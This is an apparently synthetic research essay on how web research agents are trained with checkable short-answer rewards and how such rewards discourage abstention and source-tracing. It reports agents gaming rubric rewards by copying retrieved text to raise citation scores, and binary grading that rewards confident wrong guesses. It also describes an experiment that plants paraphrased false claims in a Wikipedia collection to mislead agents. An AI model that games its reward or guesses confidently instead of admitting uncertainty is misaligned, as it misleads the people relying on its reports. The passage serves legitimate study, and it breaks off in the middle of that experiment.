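# Verifiability bias in choosing training tasks for web research agents

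## How web research agents are trained and why checkable answers became the usual reward

A web research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages over many steps and writes an answer. Companies usually sell these agents under the name "deep research". The user types a question, waits (5 to 30 minutes in the first version of OpenAI's product) and gets either a brief answer or an open-ended report. An open-ended report is a long, cited answer to a question with no single correct text. OpenAI intended its product for people who do demanding knowledge work in finance, science, policy and engineering, and for shoppers considering an expensive purchase (*Introducing deep research*, 2025).

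Developers make web research agents by training general-purpose language models further, which requires tasks and a way to score the results. The easiest tasks to score are questions with one short correct answer, such as a name, date or number, because a program can compare the agent's answer with a stored key. A verifiable reward is a training score that comes from checking an output against a key or rule, without a person judging its quality. Much real research has no key, because sources contradict each other, many pages repeat one flawed original, or the evidence doesn't settle the question. Verifiability bias is the tendency to choose training tasks because their answers are easy to check, whether or not they represent the work the agent is wanted for. This bias could matter a lot or hardly at all. An agent that learns to track down obscure football results may also get better at weighing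 economic studies, or it may pick up habits that get in the way, and readers who rely on its reports will have trouble telling which has happened.

### From query to answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop. The model is instructed to reason first, then write either a search query or a final answer, each between its own pair of markers. When the model finishes a query, a program pauses it, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text. The model continues from that longer text, so it can use the results in its reasoning before it searches again or answers. If the output contains neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling the model to rethink. The loop ends when the model answers or takes its last permitted action.

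Later agents keep the loop and add tools. The agent in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) can search the general web, read pages and search paragraphs of scientific papers, and it attaches citations as it writes. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second, smaller model reads pages for the agent. It takes a page and a query and returns either a brief answer or a notice that the page lacks the information, so the agent never sees the full text.

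### Imitation, human comparisons and verifiable rewards

There are three main ways to train such a loop, and developers often use them in sequence.

Imitation trains the agent to reproduce each next action in complete records of good research sessions, produced by people or by a stronger model. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that imitation reliably teaches formats and tool syntax. However, they note that the agent copies one particular way of breaking up a problem. It also gets no practice at recovering from its own errors or from useless search results, because every step in training follows a correct earlier step.

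Training on human comparisons takes less human effort. Raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers then either train the agent directly on those choices or use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. The reward model can then score new answers without further human work.

Reinforcement learning lets the agent attempt a task, scores the result and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score can come from a reward model. With a verifiable reward it comes from a key, and the simplest case is the exact-match reward that Jin and colleagues used: 1 if the final answer matches the key, 0 otherwise. Alibaba's Tongyi team, in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), give the arithmetic for a common version of the method. The model attempts the same question *G* times.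 Attempt *i* earns a reward *Rᵢ*, and the quantity that drives learning is its advantage over the group:

*Aᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − mean(*R₁*, …, *R_G*)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two of them reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update makes the text the model wrote in the two successful attempts more probable and the text it wrote in the six failures less probable. Jin and colleagues leave the pasted search results out of this calculation, since the model did not write them. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, which is why the Tongyi team discard questions that their starting model always or never solves.

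This scheme assigns one number to the whole session, so a shrewd judgement about an unreliable page and an idle remark receive the same +0.75 if they occur in the same successful attempt. The scheme requires only a set of questions with answer keys and a reliable way to compare answers, as Li and colleagues point out, so it needs no record of how a good researcher would proceed.

### Two questions

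*WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a short-answer question. It asks in which minute the decisive goal of a football match was scored, without naming the match. The clues are indirect: a World Cup that ended without a knockout final, an official from that tournament who later led a Second Division club to victory over a First Division giant, and a scorer rejected by his boyhood club. The World Cup is the 1950 tournament, the official is George Reader, and the club is Southampton, which beat Manchester United in the 1976 FA Cup final with a goal by Bobby Stokes. The stored answer is "83rd minute".

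The question of whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment among low-paid workers has no answer key. Some economic studies find job losses, while others find few or none. A useful report would explain what each study found, why the results might differ (the size of the increase, the regions compared, the data), how much weight each study deserves and how much remains uncertain.

Finding things on the web helps with both questions. The minimum-wage question also requires evidence weighing, which means deciding how much each source should count when sources conflict, repeat one another or differ in quality. For this question, it also helps to go back to the primary source, the document that first or directly establishes a fact, rather than pages that repeat it. Parts of the question also require abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence does not settle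 the question.

| Skill | Cup-final question | Minimum-wage question |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a vague description into queries | Most of the difficulty | Useful at the start |
| Following a trail and backing out of dead ends | Essential | Needed to find less prominent studies |
| Knowing when to stop | One candidate fits every clue | New studies no longer change the picture |
| Evidence weighing | Slight: most pages agree on the minute | The centre of the task |
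| Reaching the primary source | Optional: an accurate copy serves as well | Important: ten articles may repeat one study |
| Abstention | Never the right response, since an answer exists | Right for some parts of the question |
| Synthesis and stating uncertainty | None: the answer is two words | Most of the written report |

The difference is one of degree, because short-answer questions can also require some weighing of evidence. One page might give the wrong minute for Stokes's goal, and an agent that checks a second page and trusts the match report instead has weighed the evidence a little. Anyone who hopes that short-answer training improves the harder skills is relying on cases like this.

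### WebGPT and open-ended questions in 2021

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the first well-known agent of this kind, learned mostly from questions without answer keys. It was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned to operate a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the situation, including the question and the visible part of the current page, and issued one command, such as running a search, following a link, finding a phrase, scrolling, going back, or quoting a passage. Quoting a passage saved it with its page title and domain. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations. Another command ended the session without an answer, for nonsensical or controversial questions.

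Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. One example asks why we decided that certain words were "bad". The team collected around 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser, 92% of them for ELI5 questions, and around 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers, 98% of them for ELI5 questions. Raters considered factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. The references were meant to let raters judge accuracy without repeating the research, though the team had reservations about this approach.

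About 16,000 of the comparisons went into training the final reward models. A reward model assigns each answer a number *r*, on a scale where the gap between two answers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They preferred them to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time, after the team removed citations for fairness. The model was trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning. It generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. Raters preferred answers selected this way to those from imitation alone 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from reinforcement learning. Combining reinforcement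 learning with selection was not significantly better than selection alone.

When the WebGPT team used reinforcement learning, it took 90% of the questions from ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, and 10% from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The recipes published in 2025 mostly favoured short-answer questions instead. WebGPT's results show that a team could train an agent on open-ended questions with a few tens of thousands of human judgements, and that raters liked the answers. They show less clearly whether the answers weighed conflicting evidence well, since raters' preferences reflect several qualities besides accuracy.

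### The published recipes of 2025 and 2026

*Search-R1* appeared in March 2025. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, its training data combined Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two public collections of factual questions. The reward depended only on the final answer. The model was instructed to give that answer "without detailed illustrations", so explaining the evidence was not part of the task.

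Liu and colleagues then generated about 40,000 harder question-answer pairs, including the cup-final question, and trained a model that searched over an average of 16 turns. The Tongyi team automated the process further, generating questions with no human annotation. They formally define the agent's last action as writing an in-depth report for the user, but the reward is "a pure 0 or 1 signal of answer correctness". A 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues has a similar mismatch. They describe deep research as producing free-form, long-form answers, but they train on three collections of factual questions and test on 1,176 questions that all call for short answers.

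Other groups have started to train on reports. Shao and colleagues used only long-form questions for reinforcement learning and scored the answers with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. A judge model, a language model that scores another model's output, applies the criteria one at a time. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, took a similar approach, using rubrics derived from expert comparisons. *S1-DeepResearch*, from June 2026, combines closed-ended questions with open-ended exploration.

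| System | Training questions | What the training signal measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | 90% ELI5, 10% trivia in reinforcement learning | Predicted human preference | Nakano and colleagues |
| Search-R1 (2025) | Factual questions from two public sets | Exact match with the key | Jin and colleagues; Li and colleagues for the data |
| WebExplorer (2025) | About 40,000 synthetic short-answer questions | Correctness of the short answer | Liu and colleagues; Lv and colleagues for the reward |
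| Tongyi DeepResearch (2025) | Synthetic question-answer pairs | 1 or 0 for correctness | *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* |
| Wan and colleagues' agent (2026) | Factual questions from three public sets | A judge model's comparison with the key | Wan and colleagues |
| DR Tulu (2026) | About 9,000 long-form prompts in reinforcement learning | Rubric scores, plus format, search and citation rewards | Shao and colleagues |
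| Lv and colleagues' agents (2026) | Open-ended report queries | Rubric scores | Lv and colleagues |
| S1-DeepResearch (2026) | Closed-ended and open-ended tasks | Verification of whole research sessions on several dimensions | *S1-DeepResearch* |

Shao and colleagues say that developers train most open deep research agents on short-answer tasks that are easy to verify. The abstract of *S1-DeepResearch* makes much the same complaint about training datasets. Both teams are presenting an alternative and benefit if the rest of the field looks narrow, but a survey by Li and colleagues provides a fair amount of independent support. Its table of training regimes lists fifteen systems, all of which use an outcome reward, defined in the survey as a score for the correctness of the final answer. The table covers only papers from February to September 2025 that use reinforcement learning, and it includes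 one project about writing, where "correctness" must mean something looser. Still, the claim looks right for open agents published in 2025. The later rows above show why it should be limited to that year.

### What the large companies have disclosed

Commercial agents are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is the most informative company document. OpenAI trained the original agent with reinforcement learning on new browsing datasets that ranged from "objective auto-gradable tasks with ground truth answers" to open-ended tasks with rubrics. A reasoning model graded the responses against the answer key or the rubric. The card does not give the proportions, so an agent with 95% short-answer training and one with 20% would both fit the description. OpenAI's product is therefore not a clear example of training on short answers alone.

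In its launch announcement, OpenAI warned that the agent might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. These skills are close to those in the lower half of the table above, so the mix of training tasks may be part of the reason. On a test of social bias reported in the system card, the agent chose correctly on 95% of clear questions but only 63% of ambiguous ones, where the right choice was often "unknown". But OpenAI found the same reluctance to choose "unknown" in o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, so training on browsing tasks can hardly be the whole explanation.

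Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, a post from December 2025, attributes the agent's abilities to "multi-step reinforcement learning for search" and describes training to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and maximise report quality. It does not specify which questions the agent practised on or how its work was scored. The aim of improving report quality suggests that scoring involved more than a short answer key, though Google could have improved quality in several ways. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026), published in April 2026, announced successors built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and promised better analysis, a claim about the product rather than its training.

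The open papers discuss Anthropic's research agent only from the outside. Shao and colleagues list "Claude-Sonnet Search" among the closed systems they compare with their own, and the Tongyi team cite Anthropic's product in a field they describe as mostly closed-source. These mentions give no information about training tasks or rewards, so Anthropic's agent is not evidence for or against the claim that short answers dominate.

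### Why developers chose keys

Developers most often cite cost as their reason for rewarding checkable answers. The Tongyi team call manual annotation of research-level problems and sessions extremely time-consuming and costly, and Wan and colleagues say much the same of training with human feedback. Lv and colleagues recruited 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, to compare pairs of long reports for more than 5,000 queries. At least three experts judged each pair, for a total of over 15,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores, since one pass through 40,000 questions at eight attempts each produces 320,000 outputs to score. That is about fifteen times the number of comparisons that Nakano and colleagues collected in total. A program can check that many short answers at almost no cost.

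A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score unlimited new answers, as WebGPT had already shown. The cost of human judgement therefore does not fully explain why checkable answers became the usual reward. Running a model to score answers also takes computation. Lv and colleagues trained their agents on 32 graphics processors and needed another 192 for the scoring model. Jin and colleagues avoided learned reward models, citing the extra computation and the sensitivity of language models to the form of reward in large-scale training.

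Agents can game a reward model or rubric because it only approximates quality, and training pushes them towards whatever the approximation favours. To limit this, Nakano and colleagues added a penalty that kept their agent close to its imitation-trained starting point. Shao and colleagues mention agents copying retrieved text word for word because it raised their citation scores. An answer key offers much less to exploit, because an agent that answers "73rd minute" when the key has "83rd minute" is marked wrong however confidently it writes.

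Answer keys should also make scoring less noisy. Experts can disagree about which of two reports is better, which is why Lv and colleagues took a majority vote, whereas a program gives the same answer the same score every time. But that score can still be wrong. If the key is "83rd minute", exact matching gives zero to "minute 83", which is correct but in a different form. A popular alternative, the F1 score, measures word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's words that appear in the key) and recall (the share of the key's words that appear in the agent's answer). F1 gives 0.5 to both "minute 83" and the wrong answer "73rd minute", because each has two words and shares one with the key. Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a cheap judge model that compares the answer with the key, and performance rose substantially. The judge agreed with a stronger one 97.62%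 of the time, which is plausible for deciding whether two short phrases mean the same thing.

Answer keys can be wrong. Wan and colleagues found incorrect question-answer pairs in several standard test sets and removed them before testing. OpenAI reported that its agent sometimes lost marks for listing children of a well-known person who were missing from an outdated key. A person reading the sources would have marked the agent's answer correct.

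Benchmarks add a less explicit pressure. Tests such as BrowseComp, a collection of questions whose short answers are very hard to find, also score answers against keys, so a team that wants to lead them has good reason to train on similar questions. Liu and colleagues aimed to match BrowseComp's difficulty but acknowledged that such hard questions are rare in typical use, which describes verifiability bias fairly exactly. The choice can still be reasonable, because reinforcement learning benefits from a steady reward that is easy to compute and hard to game. A noisy reward for the right task could easily produce a worse agent than a clean reward for a similar task.

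### Neglect, damage and transfer

Whether that choice had a downside for developers depends on how training affects the skills that the answer key does not score. Researchers can measure this by testing how well a model weighs the conflicting minimum-wage studies, training it on thousands of questions like the cup-final one, and testing it again. If the score stays about the same, the outcome is neglect. If it falls, the outcome is damage. If it rises even though the skill was never directly rewarded, the outcome is transfer.

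If the problem is neglect, a developer would need to add something to the training. If it is damage, more short-answer training would make matters worse, so the developer would have to change or limit it. Strong transfer would mean that the easily checked reward was a good choice.

Much of the available evidence compares finished agents, which makes it hard to distinguish the three outcomes. Suppose an agent trained on reports writes a better account of the minimum-wage literature than one trained on short answers. The short-answer agent may have got worse during training, stayed the same, or improved less than the other, and the gap between them would look the same in each case. The two agents probably also started from different base models and learned from different data. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers have to give the same model the same test before and after short-answer training.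 They also have to measure each skill separately, because an agent could become better at finding the minimum-wage studies but less likely to acknowledge that they do not settle the question.

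## What theory predicts when only checkable answers are rewarded

Theory can narrow down what to look for in before-and-after tests, which are expensive. A developer who trains on checkable answers selects questions and then decides how to score the answers, and bias can enter at either step. A better scoring rule changes how the agent treats the questions it practises on, but it doesn't make up for the questions the developer left out.

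### Building a question backwards

BrowseComp, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues set out to match, has 1,266 questions, according to *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) quotes one about a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father had worked in law enforcement for over thirty years.

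*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) follows BrowseComp's design, and its annotators work backwards from an answer that anyone can verify. They collect the evidence for it, then write a question that can be answered only after a difficult search. Nobody would think of the television question before knowing its answer. An author working backwards would pick the series, look up the cast and note facts that point to the actors without naming them.

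Each fact is a constraint. Let *S*₀ be the set of all possible answers and *Sₙ* the set that satisfies the first *n* constraints. Adding a constraint can only shrink the set, and the author adds them until |*Sₙ*| = 1. With invented numbers, there might be 3,000 series from the 1990s, of which 200 had an actor born in Tennessee. Perhaps 15 of those also had a Caribbean immigrant in the cast, two of the 15 had the officer's child, and one of the two was short-lived. The agent has to find that series among the 3,000 candidates, whereas the author knew it from the start.

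When a second annotator finds another candidate that fits, Aji and colleagues add what they call a fingerprint, such as the fact that a book contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats. This clue doesn't help with the search, but it identifies which of the matching books is the intended answer.

Developers have automated the procedure to produce training questions in bulk. *DeepDive* (2025) takes a random walk through a knowledge graph and uses a language model to obscure the details along the path. A knowledge graph is a database of people, places and works linked by their relations. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) nests the constraints, so that solving one set identifies something the agent needs for the next. The cup-final question has this structure because the agent must identify the official before it can identify his club.

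Obscuring the clues often leaves a question with several valid answers, according to *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), so pipelines need a check for uniqueness. In *TRACE* (2026), a second model receives the question and the source documents but not the proposed answer, and the pipeline discards the question unless the second model derives the same answer. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), human verifiers look for other possible answers and remove any question with more than one valid answer. *KARL* (2026) removes questions that a judge model flags as ambiguous.

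These precautions are sensible, and they exclude the minimum-wage question. Suppose a pipeline proposed it with "yes, employment falls" as the answer key. If the studies support "yes" and "no" about equally well, a second model would agree with the key roughly half the time. The question would pass three independent checks one time in eight, and ten checks about one time in a thousand. More careful checking therefore removes more of the contested questions. Any that remain do harm, because they reward the agent for taking one side. Aji and colleagues also exclude contested questions through their guidelines, which call for factual questions "rather than essay-like or opinionated" ones.

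Rewarding only checkable answers excludes only disagreements that the evidence leaves unresolved. A question with an answer key can still involve conflicting sources if one of them settles the matter, as a match report would settle the minute of Stokes's goal. A developer can also break a contested question into checkable parts, for example by asking what change in employment a particular study reported. But combining those parts into an overall verdict can't be checked in the same way, because two competent economists could weigh the same studies differently. *QUEST* (2026) similarly argues that single-answer questions mainly teach fact seeking, while many research tasks require an agent to reconcile information from several sources.

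Missing evidence is easier to turn into a training task than conflicting evidence. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) takes a fixed collection of documents, hides every passage that gives the answer, and makes abstention the correct response. This works because the researchers control the documents. On the live web, a developer would struggle to show that no page contains the answer.

### When a guess pays

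Suppose a right answer earns +1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs a penalty *λ* (lambda). If the agent's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*λ*) = *p*(1 + *λ*) − *λ*

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when this expression is positive, which means

*p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*)

Yang and colleagues prove the same rule for the reward they use to train a search agent. Take an agent that has a candidate for the cup-final question and a 30% chance of being right:

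| Penalty *λ* | Answering pays above | Expected reward for the 30% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.30 − 2.10 = −1.80 | Abstain |

An exact-match reward sets the penalty for a wrong answer, *λ*, to 0. Wrong answers and abstentions both earn nothing, so any guess with some chance of matching the key has a higher expected reward than abstaining. A guess with a 30% chance of matching breaks even with abstention at *λ* = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

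Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a more general result. They call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Under such a grader, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. An abstention always scores 0. Some other response must be correct, and there are finitely many responses, so at least one has a positive probability of being correct and therefore a positive expected score. The preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists ten popular benchmarks, nine of which use binary grading.

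The proof assumes that a correct answer exists, and backward construction guarantees that one does. Question selection and scoring therefore reinforce each other. The scoring rule gives the agent no incentive to abstain, and the selected questions never include one where abstaining would be right.

Binary benchmark scores hide differences between kinds of failure. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) analyses 63 questions from BrowseComp-Plus that a search agent failed. On 33 of them the agent gave no answer, and in some of these cases it honestly reported that it could find nobody who matched every clue. On the other 30 it named a wrong candidate who matched some of the clues, and cited a source each time. An honest non-answer would serve a reader much better than a wrong name with a citation, but both score zero. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) also counts abstention as failure when choosing its synthetic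 questions, keeping only those that two target models both fail.

The group method from the previous section turns the same score into training pressure. Suppose that in eight attempts at a question, the agent guesses right once, guesses wrong four times and abstains three times. The mean reward is 0.125, so the right guess has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the other seven attempts has −0.125. The update therefore discourages each abstention as much as each wrong guess. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the agent gets no encouragement to abstain on questions it can't answer. The pressure against abstaining comes only from questions on which a guess is sometimes right.

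The rule describes the policy that collects the most reward, but training may not find that policy, so the rule doesn't determine how fast an agent stops abstaining or whether it stops completely. Yang and colleagues measured a large drop in abstention after exact-match training, which the next section covers.

Exact match also gives an agent little reason to check where a claim comes from. Suppose the first page an agent reads agrees with the answer key 95% of the time. An agent that always stops there averages a reward of 0.95 per question, and one that traces every claim to its primary source can average at most 0.05 more. Yang and colleagues make the same point about the clean question sets in common use, which reward an agent for stopping at the first passage that states an answer. Their reward gives only partial credit for a right answer if the agent never retrieved the primary passage.

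Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can decide when to guess. They tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At penalties of 3 and 9, where a model should answer only if it is more than 75% or 90% confident, respectively, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained every time. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether the models were overconfident because guesses had been rewarded or for other reasons.

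### Skills that the reward does not measure

For abstention, the theory at least gives a direction. For evidence weighing and synthesis it doesn't, and a little calculus shows why.

Let *C* be the model's expected score on the checked questions and *J* its level in some unrewarded skill, such as weighing the minimum-wage studies. Both depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The gradient ∇*C* is the direction in which a change to those numbers raises *C* fastest. A small training step of size *η* moves the parameters by *η*∇*C*, and the resulting change in *J* is approximately

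Δ*J* ≈ *η* (∇*J* · ∇*C*)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two gradients component by component and adding the results. The mathematics does not determine whether the inner product is positive (transfer), zero (neglect) or negative (damage).

Suppose a model has two parameters, one for how persistently it searches and one for how readily it commits to an answer. Let ∇*C* = (3, 1), so the checked score rises mostly with persistence and slightly with readiness to commit. Let ∇*J* = (2, −4), so weighing improves with persistence and worsens with early commitment. The inner product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−4) = 2, so training on checked questions improves the weighing. Once the model searches thoroughly, it has less to gain from persistence, and ∇*C* might become (1, 1). If ∇*J* is unchanged, the inner product is then 2 − 4 = −2, and further training on the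 same questions makes the weighing worse. A single test at the end of training could miss this, because the early gain and the later loss might cancel out.

Gradients for related tasks in the same model don't point in random directions. Both tasks require reading pages and keeping track of claims, so some overlap seems likely. If the directions were random, neglect would be the usual outcome, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. The formula also holds only for small steps, while real training takes many steps based on noisy estimates of ∇*C*. Many recipes include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which should limit both damage and transfer.

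### Measured and unmeasured duties

Economists have studied a similar problem in setting pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), model a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the tests and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

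In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each duty, bears a personal cost that depends on the whole combination, and receives pay that rises with the measured results. A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let *e*₁ be effort on the measured duty and *e*₂ effort on the unmeasured one, and let the worker's personal cost be

½*e*₁² + ½*e*₂² + *k e*₁*e*₂ − *m e*₂

Here *m* is the satisfaction that the worker takes in the unmeasured duty without being paid for it, and *k* describes how the two duties interact. The worker picks the *e*₂ that makes this cost lowest, which is

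*e*₂ = *m* − *k e*₁

Higher pay for measured results raises *e*₁, the effort on the measured duty. If the two duties compete for the same hours, *k* is positive and *e*₂, the effort on the unmeasured duty, falls. With *m* = 4 and *k* = 0.5, raising *e*₁ from 2 to 6 cuts *e*₂ from 3 to 1. If *k* is zero, *e*₂ does not change. If *k* is negative, work on one duty makes the other easier, and *e*₂ rises. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should weaken the incentive on the measured duty when the duties compete, in some cases by paying a fixed wage, and strengthen it when they help each other.

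Like this worker, web research agents have limited effort. Yang and colleagues allow at most four searches per question, so an agent that uses one to trace a repeated claim has one fewer for finding the next clue. Commercial agents have larger budgets, but each extra page still takes time and money. A developer's training budget is also limited, and computation used for cup-final questions isn't available for reports.

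The analogy is weaker for skill. A teacher who stops encouraging curiosity still knows how to do it and can start again when the pay scheme changes. Training changes the agent itself, so it may lack the skill when a user asks for a report, even though no reward is at stake by then. But practice also builds skills that are fixed in the 1991 model, and many of these serve both kinds of task. An agent that learns to read a statistical table correctly, or to notice that two articles copy the same press release, can use this on the minimum-wage question as well, so *k* would be negative for such skills.

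In Holmström and Milgrom's model, rewarding what is measurable leads to neglect of the rest only when the duties compete, though people often cite it without that condition. The model doesn't determine the sign of *k*, just as the gradient argument doesn't determine the sign of the inner product. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the duties, so that one worker does what the employer can measure and another does what it can't. A developer could similarly use a verifiable reward to train one model to search, and leave the weighing and writing to a second model.

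### The case for short-answer training

An agent can't weigh a study it never found. Suppose an agent finds the decisive evidence 30% of the time and, when it does, weighs it correctly 70% of the time. It then gets the whole task right 21% of the time. Perfect weighing would raise that only to 30%, whereas doubling the chance of finding the evidence would raise it to 42%. As long as search is the weaker skill, a developer gains more by training search, and short-answer questions train it directly.

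There is decent evidence that search is the weaker skill. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on questions whose evidence was scattered among about 40 million documents. Every model scored below 35% on the full test, mostly because it failed to find or open the documents it needed. All the questions have answer keys, so the test couldn't have revealed much about how the models handle contested evidence.

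Yang and colleagues came closer to that by adding eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a document collection while leaving the primary source in place. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had answered correctly before the copies were added, it retrieved the primary passage only 20% of the time. It switched to the false answer in 31% of cases when it had the passage and in 70% when it didn't, or about 62% overall. If it had always found the passage and otherwise behaved the same, it would have switched in 31% of cases. If it had weighed the passage perfectly but searched no better, it would still have switched in about 56%. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of better search somewhat, since the questions on which the model found the passage may have been easier. The passage also stated the answer outright, which no single minimum-wage study does.

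Short-answer questions also penalise some kinds of bad judgement. The agent that named 30 wrong candidates chose someone each time who matched only part of the description. Exact-match grading gives no reward for a partial match, so training should favour an agent that checks the last clue before it answers. Weighing evidence includes rejecting an attractive explanation because one fact doesn't fit, and economists do this too.

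Rewarding judgement directly might also make it worse. Suppose a grader's score for a report is *J* + *B*, where *B* is a systematic error such as a liking for confident prose. A training step on that score changes *J* by approximately

Δ*J* ≈ *η* (|∇*J*|² + ∇*J* · ∇*B*)

The first term always helps, but the second can outweigh it. In the two-parameter model, |∇*J*|² = 2² + 4² = 20. If the grader strongly favours early commitment, with ∇*B* = (0, 7), the second term is −28 and the total is −8. The checked questions gave +2 at the start of training, so a developer who ignored judgement would have improved it more than one who tried to reward it. With a milder bias of (0, 1), the total is +16, and rewarding judgement directly is far better. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how biased the graders are. Random error slows learning but matters less than bias because it averages out over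 many attempts.

A simple reward for abstaining can make an agent abstain far more often than theory predicts. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave search agents 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed reward for abstaining. Under the threshold rule, a reward of 0.05 should make an agent abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. But an agent trained from scratch with that reward abstained on 99.9% of questions, even though the same training without it produced an agent that was right about half the time.

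A result from Yang and colleagues suggests why. Many versions of the group method divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with no right answers, this cancels out the size of the penalty for wrong answers. With two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 3. Likewise, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining encourages it as strongly as a reward of 0.5 whenever every attempt to answer fails, which probably happens often early in training. Once the agent always abstains, all its rewards are equal, so it gets no signal to start answering again. This collapse can be avoided. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that had first imitated 5,000 search sessions abstained on only 24% of questions, even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining. Still, a developer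 who has seen a run fail this way has a good reason to prefer a plain answer key.

The case for short-answer training is strong for teaching search, fair for teaching models to resolve conflicts that a single good source can settle, and weakest for teaching abstention, because exact match rewards guessing. Better search makes abstention necessary less often, but Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will remain unanswerable however well a model searches. On the minimum-wage question, better search may even make the work left after searching harder, since a thorough agent will find more studies that disagree.

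## Experiments on how short-answer rewards change the handling of conflicting and missing evidence

An exact-match reward gives an agent no reason to abstain and little reason to trace a claim to its primary source. To find out whether training weakens these habits, researchers have to test the same model before and after. Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind, altering a copy of Wikipedia so that they knew in every case what a careful agent should answer. The models they trained are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), the agents search only Wikipedia, and every conflict between sources has a right answer. The results are therefore direct evidence about abstention and source-tracing, but only indirect evidence about disputed questions such as the minimum wage.

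### Planting copies of a false claim

The collection holds 21 million passages of about 100 words each, and every search returns three of them. The 1,114 test questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two public datasets whose questions require combining facts from several articles. For each question, the team knows which passage states the answer and treats it as the primary source. That passage establishes the fact within this closed collection, although a Wikipedia article wouldn't normally count as a primary source.

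A language model then writes short passages that assert a wrong answer without support. Yang and colleagues add one, three or eight of these paraphrased copies to the collection and leave the primary passage in place. For comparison, they also add the same passages with the right answer swapped in. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored only 0.60 to 0.68 at telling the true copies from the false ones, where 0.5 is guessing, so the style of a passage gives an agent little help.

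One question asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The article on Flannery names William Randolph Hearst, and the article on Hearst gives the year as 1887. The planted copies give 1890. Search-R1 searched once for Flannery, received three copies, and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

The main measure is the switch rate, the share of questions that an agent answers correctly using the unaltered collection but answers with the planted claim after the copies are added.

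### Did exact-match training make agents more gullible?

With eight copies, Search-R1 switched to the false claim on 66% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was trained from. The comparison is doubtful because Qwen's prompt allowed it to abstain instead of adopting the false claim, while Search-R1's official prompt had no such option.

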